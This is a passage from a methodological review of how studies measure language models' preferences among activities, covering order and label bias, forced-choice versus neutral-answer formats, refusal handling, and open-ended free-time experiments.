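With a bias of 230 points, moving an option from second to first place raises its win rate by 58 percentage points if the options are equally attractive, but by only 10 if that option has a 600-point lead. Buchanan and Foster tested this pattern directly, using pairs of portfolios that each had an expected return and a level of risk. They gave seven open-weight models 180 pairs of each of three types, in both orders, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, so that position alone decided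 the outcome.

| Type of pair | Decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| Both have equal value by the model's estimated preferences | 42% |

The zero rate comes from 1,260 comparisons. For pairs of equal value, the rate ranged from 27 percent for Gemma 2 9B to 59 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Buchanan and Foster also offered models two identical portfolios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o put nearly all of their probability on one label.

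These were financial choices, and the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. But the same logic applies to activities, so a study that uses many pairs of similar tasks needs to correct carefully for order.

The same logic helps explain why some studies find little position bias. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in which models judge two persuaders, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45 and 58 percent of the time. The other three chose the second option 60 to 65.5 percent of the time. But a model can choose the first option about half the time and still have a large α. For example, a model with a bias of 230 points would choose the first option only 55 percent of the time if one option in every pair had a 600-point lead.

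Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested an "unknown" option in each of the three answer positions on a test of social bias. Using only one fixed arrangement would have misstated the overall rate of choosing "unknown" by just 0.21 percentage points. Yet for 7.8 percent of the questions, position alone determined whether the model answered or chose "unknown".

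### Labels

Early research attributed much of this bias to labels. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on exam-style questions. LLaMA 30B answered 53 percent of the questions correctly in their original order, 68 percent when the right answer was always A, and 41 percent when it was always D.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the bias came from an option's letter or its position. In one test, they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be B. In another, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its answer. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters or positions of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, this was 5.5 percentage points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that most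 of the bias came from a tendency to produce certain letters, whichever options those letters labelled. Some other models, including LLaMA 30B, still showed a clear bias without letters.

Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly left the spread at 6.1 points, and asking it to think step by step reduced the spread to 4.5. The paper proposes a correction called PriDe, which treats the probability of each answer as proportional to a prior for its label multiplied by the model's belief in its content. PriDe estimates the prior from a small sample of questions, shown with the options in different orders, and then removes it from the remaining answers. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so with two options the prior plays the same role as α in the Bradley-Terry model.

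Later work makes labels look less important relative to order. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly selected tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which gave models up to 160 candidates, reversed the numbering of the list and found that choices still concentrated near the beginning. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), removing the letters increased the tendency toward the first position, but the models in that study were writing multiple-choice questions and deciding where to put the right answer, not choosing between options.

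Labels still had large effects in Oh and Demberg's experiments, which used older open-weight models. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53 percent of the answers from Llama 2 7B, 38 percent from Mistral 7B, 36 percent from Llama 3 8B and 20 percent from Llama 3.1 70B. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.6 caused some of these changes. For Llama 3.1 70B, changing only the separators between parts of the prompt changed about 11 percent of answers.

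Oh and Demberg also swapped the labels and the scenarios separately. For Mistral 7B, swapping the labels changed 10 percent of answers, while swapping the scenarios changed 78 percent. They interpret this as a preference for a particular label. But if a changed answer means that the model chose a different scenario, the result better fits a preference for a particular position, because a model that preferred the label "Case 1" would have switched scenarios in both tests.

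Zheng and colleagues based most of their results on the probabilities of the answer letters, which may exaggerate the problem. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that models trained to follow instructions are more robust when judged by the answers they write instead of by the first token.

Position bias has also declined in newer models. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that the small model Phi-3.5 chose the first of six options 4.3 percentage points more often than it was correct, and the last 7.5 points less often. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol had a bias toward the first option that was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although it kept a smaller bias against the last. Wang and colleagues also found low values for recent reasoning models, but not all were near zero. Opus 4.6's bias of 162 points on questions gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 between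 equally attractive options.

Wang and colleagues always label the first option A and the second B, so their α combines the effects of letter and position. Separating the two effects would require four versions of each question, with each task appearing in each position under each letter.

### Lists of more than two options

Most tests of how order affects activity preferences use pairs of options, so the evidence on longer lists comes mainly from other kinds of choices. The choice most like picking a pastime is in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), where models picked songs from a list. When the songs were in random order and their popularity was hidden, most models chose about equally often from every position, but Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favored songs near the top.

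Other studies with moderately long lists also find small average effects. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose among five responses to an international crisis, and each position received between 18.8 and 22.1 percent of its 29,580 answers, close to the 20 percent expected without bias. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to each dilemma, and each response reflected the values of a different cultural region. The overall association between position and choice was negligible by the usual statistical standard. But the Eastern European response was listed first in 15.5 percent of the cases where models chose it, compared with an expected 10 percent.

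When the list was very long, with 160 candidates in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, most models picked heavily from the early part, and smaller models did so especially strongly. The results for song titles and crisis responses may also understate the effect of order on a menu of detailed tasks, because both are short compared with job descriptions.

Correcting for order takes more work as the list grows, because *n* options have *n*! possible orders. Four options have 24 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Zheng and colleagues instead use rotation, which repeatedly moves the first option to the end until every option has appeared once in every position. This requires only as many versions as there are options. Rotation leaves most options next to the same neighbors, so it cannot remove an effect of comparing one task with the task just before it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, other sets of orders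 that put each option in each position once gave similar results.

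## Requiring an answer, allowing none, or allowing free text

Changing which answers are allowed can change the result even when the tasks, wording and order stay the same. A strict format accepts only A or B, a looser one also accepts "neither" or "no preference", and free text lets the model write anything before, after or instead of choosing.

Strict formats remove refusals. With "structured output", software blocks every token that would break a required format, such as a field that may contain only A or B. A model answering freely might refuse 90 percent of the time, pick A 7 percent and pick B 3 percent. If blocking the refusals leaves the ratio between A and B unchanged, the model will pick A 70 percent of the time. That looks like a moderate preference for A, a lead of about 147 Elo points, and a reader can't tell from the data that the model would usually have declined both.

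Requiring a choice can also make indifference look like a preference. A model with no preference between two tasks still has to name one, and it may name the same one every time because of some irrelevant association with the words in that option. Its choices would then be as consistent as those of a model with a strong preference.

The strictest formats also prevent a model from writing out its reasoning before it chooses, unless it has a separate reasoning stage. In free text, the model can first write a paragraph comparing two tasks, and that paragraph can affect its choice.

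### Two formats for the same twelve tasks

In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Robert Gambee compared free text with structured output on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten of the twelve tasks came from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. Five were the tasks Claude Opus 4 had most preferred, such as designing a whimsical deep-sea creature. Another five were the ones it had least preferred, all of them harmful, such as writing a guide to making a deadly opioid. The other two tasks were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Gambee worded each comparison in five ways.

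In the free-text version, the model could write up to 1,000 tokens, and a second model, GPT-4.1 nano, recorded which option the first had chosen, if any. In the structured version, the model had to choose one of the two options. Gambee fitted Bradley-Terry scores to each set of answers, with "Do nothing" fixed at zero.

Every task's score had the same sign in both formats and for both models, but the sizes often differed substantially. For some tasks, the confidence intervals from the two formats did not overlap. When they could write freely, both models often refused to choose between two disliked tasks, which made those tasks' scores much less certain.

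The agreement on signs is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem, because tasks from the two ends of another model's ranking are likely to fall clearly above or below "Do nothing" in any format. A list of ordinary office tasks would have been a harder test.

The differences in size are hard to attribute to a single cause because free text allowed both refusals and reasoning, and also added a second model to interpret the answers. Gambee suggests that the extra room to reason may explain the differences, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of forcing an answer. Four versions of the question could separate the two: with and without written reasoning, each with and without a "neither" option, all using structured output for the final answer.

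The models also only had to name a task, not perform it as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

### Five formats for one decision

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is a larger comparison of formats, but it tests whether AI agents can identify when to check with a user before acting. Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file. The model chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse.

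Ten models judged 48 scenarios five times in each of five formats. Four formats listed the options: the original menu, the same menu in varying order, a concise version, and a version written in the style of a policy. The fifth asked for a sentence or two and listed no options. The table gives the largest change from the original menu in how often each model chose to act. It also gives each model's consistency, which is the share of scenarios in the main study where the model gave the same answer all five times.

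| Model | Same answer five times | Largest shift (points) | Format with largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.6% | 4.2 | Policy |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 11.7 | Policy |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.0% | 17.1 | Policy |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 8.3 | Policy |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.6% | 30.0 | Policy |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.1% | 8.3 | Policy |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 23.8 | Open-ended |
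| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 47.5 | Policy |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.0% | 52.5 | Policy |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 52.6% | 17.5 | Open-ended |

More consistent models generally shifted less, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Chance alone would give inconsistent models somewhat larger shifts, but with 240 answers per format it could not produce a shift of 50 points. The pattern also doesn't hold for every pair of models. Terra was more consistent than Luna, but its largest shift was more than three times Luna's.

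For eight of the ten models, rewriting the menu as a policy changed the answers more than removing the menu. The difference between free text and forced choice is therefore not necessarily larger than the difference between two versions of a forced-choice question, and a study that compares only one version of each cannot show how much of the difference comes from the format.

Free text also has to be scored. Two models, Luna and Flash-Lite, sorted the open answers into the four decisions. They could code 1,310 of the 1,440 answers; the other 130 were Qwen responses that failed because of technical errors at the provider. The two coders agreed on one of the four decisions for only 1,095 answers. When Pochampally used only the coder from a different model family, Terra's estimated rate of acting rose from 57.9 to 67.5 percent. The choice of coder can therefore shift the estimate as much as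 the response format does for some models.

These are judgments about permission, where some answers are better than others, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a choice between two harmless pastimes. But the study also compared the models' judgments with their actions, which Gambee's did not. When the models carried out the same tasks with tools, all ten asked the user less often. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The prompts for the two settings also differed in several other ways, including whether they displayed the proposed action, so having to act may not fully explain the drop.

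### Offering an "indifferent" answer

Researchers usually cannot check whether a forced choice hides indifference, because nobody knows the model's preference. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, avoided this problem by having models choose for an invented user whose preferences were stated in the prompt.

In one test, the user was described as having a particular attitude to risk and no preference between vivid and muted finishes. The model then chose between two options, such as a tangerine phone case and a pewter one. The researchers changed the user from risk-seeking to cautious and measured how much the model's answers changed. Since the user had no color preference in either case, the ideal change was zero. A second version of the question added two answer options, one for indifference and one for a lack of information.

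| Model | Change with two options | Change with "indifferent" available | Share of "indifferent" answers | Risk effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 37% | under 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 26% | 86% | 98% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 83% | 56% | 62% | 102% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 94% | 94% | 21% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 60% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53% | 29% | 77% | 79% |

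With two options, Qwen3 32B almost completely changed its color choices when only the attitude to risk changed. Yet when asked what the description stated about color, it assigned a probability of about 98 percent to the right answer, indifference. The model could identify the indifference but did not act on it when forced to choose. The researchers read the answer probabilities directly, so the model wrote no reasoning in either version, and the improvement came from the longer menu alone.

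The extra answers made no difference for Gemma 2 on color. With OLMo 2, the "indifferent" option seemed to work almost perfectly on the color questions, but the user's attitude to risk came through in questions about risk only 13 percent as much as it did with descriptions that did not mention color (last column). This suggests that the model extended the user's indifference about color to questions where the user had a clear preference.

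Ren and colleagues also point out that someone who is indifferent between two options won't necessarily choose each half the time. A person who doesn't care about color may take the pewter case every time because it is closer. A 50 percent choice rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for indifference.

Models often choose a neutral answer when allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to prioritize one of two values, such as privacy or truthfulness, but also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these two answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. This rate overstates true indifference, because "Depends" is a sensible reply to a question with no context, but a forced choice would have recorded a clear priority every time.

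Two studies of social bias give more support to forcing an answer. *SPAGBias* (2026) asked models which gender is more likely to be found in a given place. When it added "neither" to the options, many answers moved to that option, which hid a bias that the two-option question had revealed. When models still named a gender, it was almost always the same one, so forcing had exposed the bias rather than created it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that a neutral option rarely moved results by more than 5 percentage points, and that the remaining answers closely matched the forced ones. On one of its tests, however, Qwen2.5 32B chose the neutral option in 99.7 percent of comparisons, so very few answers remained to compare with the forced ones.

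Requiring a model to choose an answer helps detect a weak tendency, but it cannot distinguish a weak tendency from an accidental one. Also asking the question with a neutral answer available gives some evidence of which it is.

### How an opt-out sets the zero point

Scores from forced choices have no natural zero, so Gambee, like Anthropic, set zero at the score of an opt-out. A model should then choose a task at +200 Elo points over doing nothing 76 percent of the time, and choose doing nothing over a task at −200 equally often.

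Another method is to allow "neither" as an answer to every comparison. If the Bradley-Terry model extends to three answers, each answer's share is proportional to 10^(s/400), where *s* is its Elo score and "neither" has a score of 0. The table applies this to three pairs of tasks. In each pair, the two tasks' scores differ by 200 points.

| Scores of the two tasks | Better task, forced choice | Better task, "neither" allowed | Worse task | Neither |
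|---|---|---|---|---|
| +600 and +400 | 76% | 74% | 23% | 2% |
| +100 and −100 | 76% | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| −400 and −600 | 76% | 9% | 3% | 88% |

A forced choice gives the same result for two tasks the model likes and two it would almost always decline.

The calculation assumes that adding "neither" leaves the ratio between the other two answers unchanged, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested this condition on Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options, and found that every added option shifted the odds between the original ones. On customer messages to a bank, adding one option changed the top choice for 5 to 6 percent of messages in most cases, and for 14 to 16 percent of contested ones. On average, options unlike the original two barely shifted the odds toward either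 one. This was a classification task, but the results suggest that an opt-out could change individual close choices between activities without favoring one kind of activity overall.

The zero point can also depend on how much work is offered. In another experiment with structured output, Gambee had models choose between sequences of two tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If scores added up, two tasks that were each better than nothing would also be better than nothing together. So a task's positive score means that the model would choose it over doing nothing in that test, and a longer or more tedious version might score below zero.

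### When researchers drop refusals

Many analyses treat a refusal as missing data and fit scores to the remaining answers, which discards evidence about the tasks the model dislikes most. With the −400 and −600 pair above, a researcher who asked 30 times would expect only three or four usable answers, too few to tell which task the model prefers. In Gambee's list, 10 of the 66 possible pairs consist of two harmful tasks, and refusals would remove much of the direct evidence on how the model ranks those tasks.

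Counting a refusal as a tie keeps it in the data but pulls the two tasks' scores together, even though the model may dislike one task far more than the other. Counting it as a win for "Do nothing" over both tasks is usually more accurate, provided that the model really could have done nothing.

Allowing neutral answers and then excluding them can also change a study's main conclusion about whether models are consistent. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values twice, once from answers to abstract questions and once from choices in moral dilemmas, and excluded neutral answers from both rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when both kinds of question forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, probably because the weakest preferences dropped out. When both kinds allowed them, correlations for many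 models fell to around zero or below, because too few non-neutral answers remained to rank the values reliably.

Tests with human listeners offer a simple way to keep this information. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) let people who compared two recordings answer "no preference", and calculated their decisiveness:

decisiveness = (choices of A + choices of B) / all answers

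The first and last pairs in the table above both split 76 to 24 between A and B among decided answers, but decisiveness is 98 percent for the first pair and 12 percent for the last. Reporting decisiveness next to the split would distinguish them.

Even then, a refusal does not always mean dislike. When Haiku 4.5 refused to choose between writing Holocaust denial and planning to subvert an education system, it described the requests as a test of whether it would cooperate. In *DelegationBench*, two models read the reasons three other models had given for their decisions, without seeing the decisions. Of 146 refusals, both readers classified 41 as being about missing permission, although the menu had a separate answer for that. Researchers can ask for a one-sentence reason with each answer, as Pochampally did, to distinguish a task the model rejects from a question it finds unclear.

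## Choosing from a menu and being free to do anything

An open invitation lets a model choose activities that are not on the researchers' list, but it does not provide the material that many activities need. A model cannot repair a program unless it is given a broken one, or give relationship advice when nobody has asked for any. A model that writes about silence when free to write about anything may prefer that to debugging, or may have chosen it because there was no code to debug.

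### Free essays and free time

When Wang and colleagues let 20 models write about anything, 20 times each, the essays were very similar in tone. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 336 of the 400 "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19) and "lyrical" (17). The most frequent themes were memory (38 essays) and attention (28), and others included silence, stillness and imperfection. The models seldom wrote anything informational or instructive, although most of what they write in ordinary use is.

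In free-time sessions with a computer, the same models did very different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical objects such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and quit early, so part of the variety reflects skill rather than preference.

The experiment cannot show whether the tools caused this divergence, because the wording changed too. The essay prompt began "Write about anything you want", while the session prompt began "You have some free time. Do whatever you'd like", which suggests a break from work. The printed prompts differ, although one appendix of the paper describes them as the same. The essays were also single replies, while a session could last ten turns. Running both prompts with and without tools would separate the effects of wording and tools.

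The labels also differ. "Contemplative" describes an essay's tone, and a contemplative essay can be about any subject. Even memory, the most common theme, accounts for fewer than one essay in ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the sessions by type of activity, such as web research, creative writing or mathematical visualization. Labeling by tone would group a model that writes thoughtfully about memory with one that writes thoughtfully about fungi, while labeling by activity separates a model that draws fractals from one that reads the news. Wang and colleagues are probably right that the sessions varied more, but it is hard to say how much more without applying one measure to both settings.

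### Turning the essays into menu options

The best evidence that free writing and forced choice can agree comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment in choosing between questions, which set "leisure" questions based on free essays against real ones from Quora. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a casual question about what makes fungi so special. Leisure was the most popular of the ten categories for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points.

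The agreement is weaker below first place. Among the real questions, models most often chose concept explanation and troubleshooting, yet they rarely wrote anything instructive when free to do anything. The lack of a problem to solve may explain the absence of troubleshooting, but not why the models so seldom explained a concept, since that requires no request.

Free writing is also more uniform than the pairwise choices would predict. Suppose that leisure leads each of the other nine categories by 300 Elo points, enough to win 85 percent of pairwise choices. If a model chose among all ten at once, with each category's share proportional to 10^(s/400), leisure would get

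10^(300/400) / (10^(300/400) + 9) = 5.6 / 14.6

or about 38 percent. To reach 84 percent, the share of essays with a contemplative tone, leisure would need a lead of about 670 points over every other category. That is more than the typical gap between the most and least popular categories. The comparison is rough, because a contemplative tone is not the same thing as the leisure category and because it assumes that all ten categories are equally available. But it suggests that something besides preference makes the essays so alike, and the invitation to "write" is an obvious candidate.

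The leisure questions may also have won for reasons unrelated to leisure. In a larger set of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues found that models strongly avoided questions that contained explicit obscenity (−463 Elo points) or whose honest answer the asker would not welcome (−310). Questions based on essays about memory or fungi will rarely have either feature. A useful control would have models write essays on assigned subjects, such as real estate, and have Llama turn the essays into questions. If these questions also beat the real ones, the way Llama writes questions would explain much of the result.

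### Choosing to be free

A menu can also include options that leave the model free to choose what to do. Anthropic's task test for Claude 4 included such "free choice" tasks, and Claude Opus 4 generally preferred them to prescriptive tasks. Anthropic suggested that this may indicate that the model values autonomy.

The preference for free-choice tasks looks modest compared with the success of the leisure questions. Anthropic's summary says only that the model preferred these tasks to "many others", and its five examples of top-rated tasks are all specific, including a monologue by a time traveler and a short poem about a philosophical concept. If the prescriptive group also included the harmful tasks, 87.2 percent of which rated below doing nothing, its average would understate the appeal of ordinary work.

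The two tests differ because a leisure question gives the model a subject, of the kind models have picked when free to choose, while a model that takes the "Do anything you like" option has to come up with its own. A model could favor writing about memory whenever someone suggests it and still not choose the open-ended instruction.

The alternatives also differed. Those offered alongside the leisure questions included requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments, which models tend to avoid. For Anthropic's free-choice tasks, the alternatives included tasks involving poems and imaginary sea creatures, which are close to what a model might have produced anyway if given a free choice.

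It is still odd for a model to prefer a specific task to a free choice. A model that picks "Do anything you like" could then write the time traveler's monologue, so on a simple view of rational choice the free option should be at least as good. Models may prefer the specific request because it implies that someone wants the result, or because it gives them an idea they would not have produced by themselves.

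Anthropic also connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and spiritual language, sometimes in Sanskrit or emoji. But when Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual language appeared. The option to end the conversation changed what the model seemed to favor, even though the copies were as free to choose a subject as before.

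### Freedom in a workplace

An open invitation may produce different behavior when there is work to do. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders modeled on four public services: a city's participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalog and waterway monitoring. Each folder contained problems a model could find and work on, such as pending reviews and gaps in the records. The models could read and write files, run simple programs and end the session.

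The researchers used three open prompts: "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task", and an instruction to explore the environment and decide what to do. In a fourth prompt, they asked for a short summary of the files. They used these four prompts in 2,400 runs, which totaled 93,594 turns. They then added 600 runs with a directed prompt, in which they asked the model to look at the files and see what needed doing.

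| Prompt | Runs in which the model read the work records | Runs in which it produced a file or set itself a task |
|---|---|---|
| Open (three wordings) | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Directed | 90% | 19% |
| Explicit summary task | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The directed row covers only the nine models that were also in the main experiment. Their rates under the open prompts were 97 and 17 percent, so pointing them to the files and mentioning that something needed doing made almost no difference. Naming a task made a large difference, although in half of the runs with the summary task, the model skipped the records it was supposed to summarize.

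In the main experiment, the models spent 84.1 percent of turns looking around the folder and 27.3 percent of all turns rereading files. These figures don't show that the models like reading, and Kozachek and Srivastava make no claim about preferences. In one run, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns, which looks more like a failure to settle on anything.

The researchers could also isolate the effect of the setting, because Kozachek had earlier run the same ten models with the same four prompts in a nearly empty sandbox. On average, work material barely changed how often the open prompts led to a product, with a rate of 18.7 percent in the workplaces and 16.0 percent in the sandbox. But Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 10.7 percent in the sandbox to 32.2 percent in the workplaces, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 49.3 to 33.9 percent.

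The difference in the models' written reasoning was much larger. In 32.4 percent of open runs in the workplaces, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2 percent in the sandbox. The prompt was the same, but next to a folder of budget proposals, "Do what you want" can look like a work request with the details missing. The models could not ask anyone a question. In a real office, some of the runs counted as inactive might have begun with a question to a colleague.

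Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in the directed runs, worked on at least one planted problem in 87 percent of its runs, compared with 3.1 percent for the other nine models. Some of the difference may be because Sonnet 4.5 ran through Anthropic's Claude Code software instead of the usual interface. It also said in 97 percent of its runs that it needed an instruction, so a model that says this can still act.

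### One wording or many

Results from open invitations depend on a few sentences, and researchers have often tried only one version of them.

| Study | Models | Open wordings | Comparison of wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | One for essays, another for free time | None with the setting held fixed |
| Szeider | 6 | One | None |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | 10 | Three, plus four rewordings for two models | Yes |
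| Kwon and Zou | 16 | 36 | Mainly between styles |

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents they had no external task and "can do what you want". Each of six models ran three times for ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from each cycle became the input to the next. The agents could store memories and write to a human operator, who answered briefly.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. In four, it ran experiments on itself, for example by trying to predict its own next action. In the remaining seven, it philosophized about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 took on projects in all six of their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized in all three of its runs, and Grok 4 showed each pattern once.

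This consistency is evidence only about repeated runs of one prompt, and the low temperatures, from 0 to 0.2, made repetition more likely. Besides offering freedom, Szeider's prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and as existing in cycles, and it called the agent's closing remarks private notes to itself. These descriptions may well lead an agent to write about its own existence. Removing those sentences, while keeping the memory and the cycles, would show how much the wording contributes.

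Other open prompts come close to offering a menu. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of interacting agents, the default prompt gives each agent "no set goal" but suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting. Agents that cooperate or fight may be following those suggestions.

Giving a model tools also adds wording to the prompt, because the model reads a description of each one. Szeider (2026), in *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, describes a later experiment in which four models attempted an impossible task and rated how aversive each step was from 1 to 7. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used a tool that supposedly restored their equilibrium. A tool that supposedly checked the system's status had little effect, and neither tool changed the task. The experiment measured the models' reports rather than their choices of activity, but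 it is a reason to treat tool descriptions as part of the prompt when comparing sessions with and without tools.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used by far the most wordings. Their 36 prompts, six in each of six styles, were short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down", and some were only punctuation. The researchers collected 256,000 continuations from 16 open-weight models.

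The subjects of the texts differed by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming in 27.1 percent of texts and mathematics in 24.6 percent. Llama models most often produced literature (9.1 percent), and DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the others did (4.6 percent).

When Kwon and Zou split the prompts into two halves with equal numbers from each style, the halves gave very similar mixes of topics. The mix did differ between styles. Mathematics and programming ranked high after conversational openings, step-by-step phrases and bare punctuation, while openings like "This article presents," led more often to medicine and biology. Such openings are common in scientific abstracts, so they are topic-neutral only in that they name no topic. Each half averages over 18 prompts, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a study with a single prompt would find a similar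 mix.

These texts measure something different from the free essays because Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Without the template, a model continues a piece of text instead of answering someone. When they added it back, models often replied to the same openings by asking what the user wanted, much as some agents in the workplaces said they needed an instruction.

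The template may also help explain why free essays resemble each other. Kwon and Zou asked each of 14 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the answers also included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Wang and colleagues collected their essays through ordinary chat interfaces, so some of the similarity they found may come from the models' role as assistants.

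### Paraphrasing an open invitation

Very few researchers have reworded an open invitation while keeping everything else the same. Tagliabue and Dung used three almost identical invitations, but to collect topics for their virtual house. The closest thing to a controlled test is a small experiment in an appendix to *Read and Ignore*. Kozachek and Srivastava gave two small models four rewordings of their open prompts, ten times each in all four workplaces. Averaged over the workplaces, these are the shares of runs in which the model produced something:

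| Wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Do whatever you would like to do." | 95% | 2.5% |
| "It is entirely up to you what you do." | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| "No task has been assigned to you." | 42.5% | 5% |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 80% | 15% |

The last two sentences mean nearly the same thing, yet Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs with one and 32 of 40 with the other. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, and it had the same direction in all four workplaces. Qwen's rates were low throughout, but its reasoning varied widely. In the education folder, with the prompt "Do what you want", it said in 60 percent of runs that it needed an instruction. It said this in no runs with one rewording of that prompt and in every run with the other.

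The kind of output varied less than the amount. Llama never wrote a file with content that the researchers could confirm from the records, whatever the wording. Qwen wrote little, but it never filled a file with boilerplate.

Not every shift in the experiment is due to wording. In the budgeting folder, Llama's production rate was 53 percent with the original "Do what you want" prompt and between 80 and 100 percent with its two rewordings. But when Kozachek and Srivastava later ran the original prompt 15 more times, the rate was 100 percent. The original 53 percent may have been partly luck, or the model may have behaved differently on the later date.

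No published study appears to have run this kind of test on free writing by a leading model, with the choice of subject as the outcome. It would be cheap, since Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on all their experiments with 20 models, and the essays were a small part of that. Until someone does it, the 84 percent figure for contemplative essays is known to hold only for one sentence of instructions.

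### Sorting free output into categories

Wang and colleagues sorted the essays by having Llama 3.3 70B, at a temperature of 0, describe each one's form, tone and main theme in its own words. The model then grouped similar themes. This left too many groups, so it kept merging them until the list stabilized or reached a target of 25.

Each merge of categories affects how similar the models appear. If one model writes about childhood and another about forgetting, they share a theme when both topics are coded as "memory", but not when each has its own category. The count of 38 essays on memory therefore depends partly on where Llama stopped merging.

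Broad labels raise the same problem even without merging. Llama 3.3 70B might label almost any reflective essay contemplative, including one that a person wrote. Labeling human essays, and essays that models wrote on assigned subjects, would show how unusual 84 percent is. Repeating the labeling with another model would also help, since Llama wrote 20 of the essays.

Wang and colleagues had 20 models code the Quora questions, and the models' agreement varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.82 for whether a question was obscene but only 0.39 for its emotional tone. Judging the tone of an essay is a different task, but the low figure is a reason not to rely on one coder for it.

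Coding errors can hide a difference between models. Suppose 60 percent of one model's texts are about mathematics and the rest about computer science, while the proportions are reversed for another model. If the coder mistakes each subject for the other a fifth of the time, the measured shares of mathematics will be 56 and 44 percent, and a gap of 20 points will shrink to 12. Errors can also create a difference. If a coder tends to call first-person texts contemplative, two models that write about the same subjects will seem to differ when one uses "I" more often.

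Kwon and Zou checked the labels from their main labeler, GPT-OSS 120B, against labels from a Gemini model and a Claude model on about 33,000 texts. All three gave the same category to 63 percent of the texts, and they disagreed most often over neighboring fields such as medicine and biology. The main result held, with each labeler putting more than half of GPT-OSS's output in mathematics or programming. But the gap in technical difficulty between GPT-OSS and the other model families was smaller when Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the texts than when Claude Opus 4.5 did.

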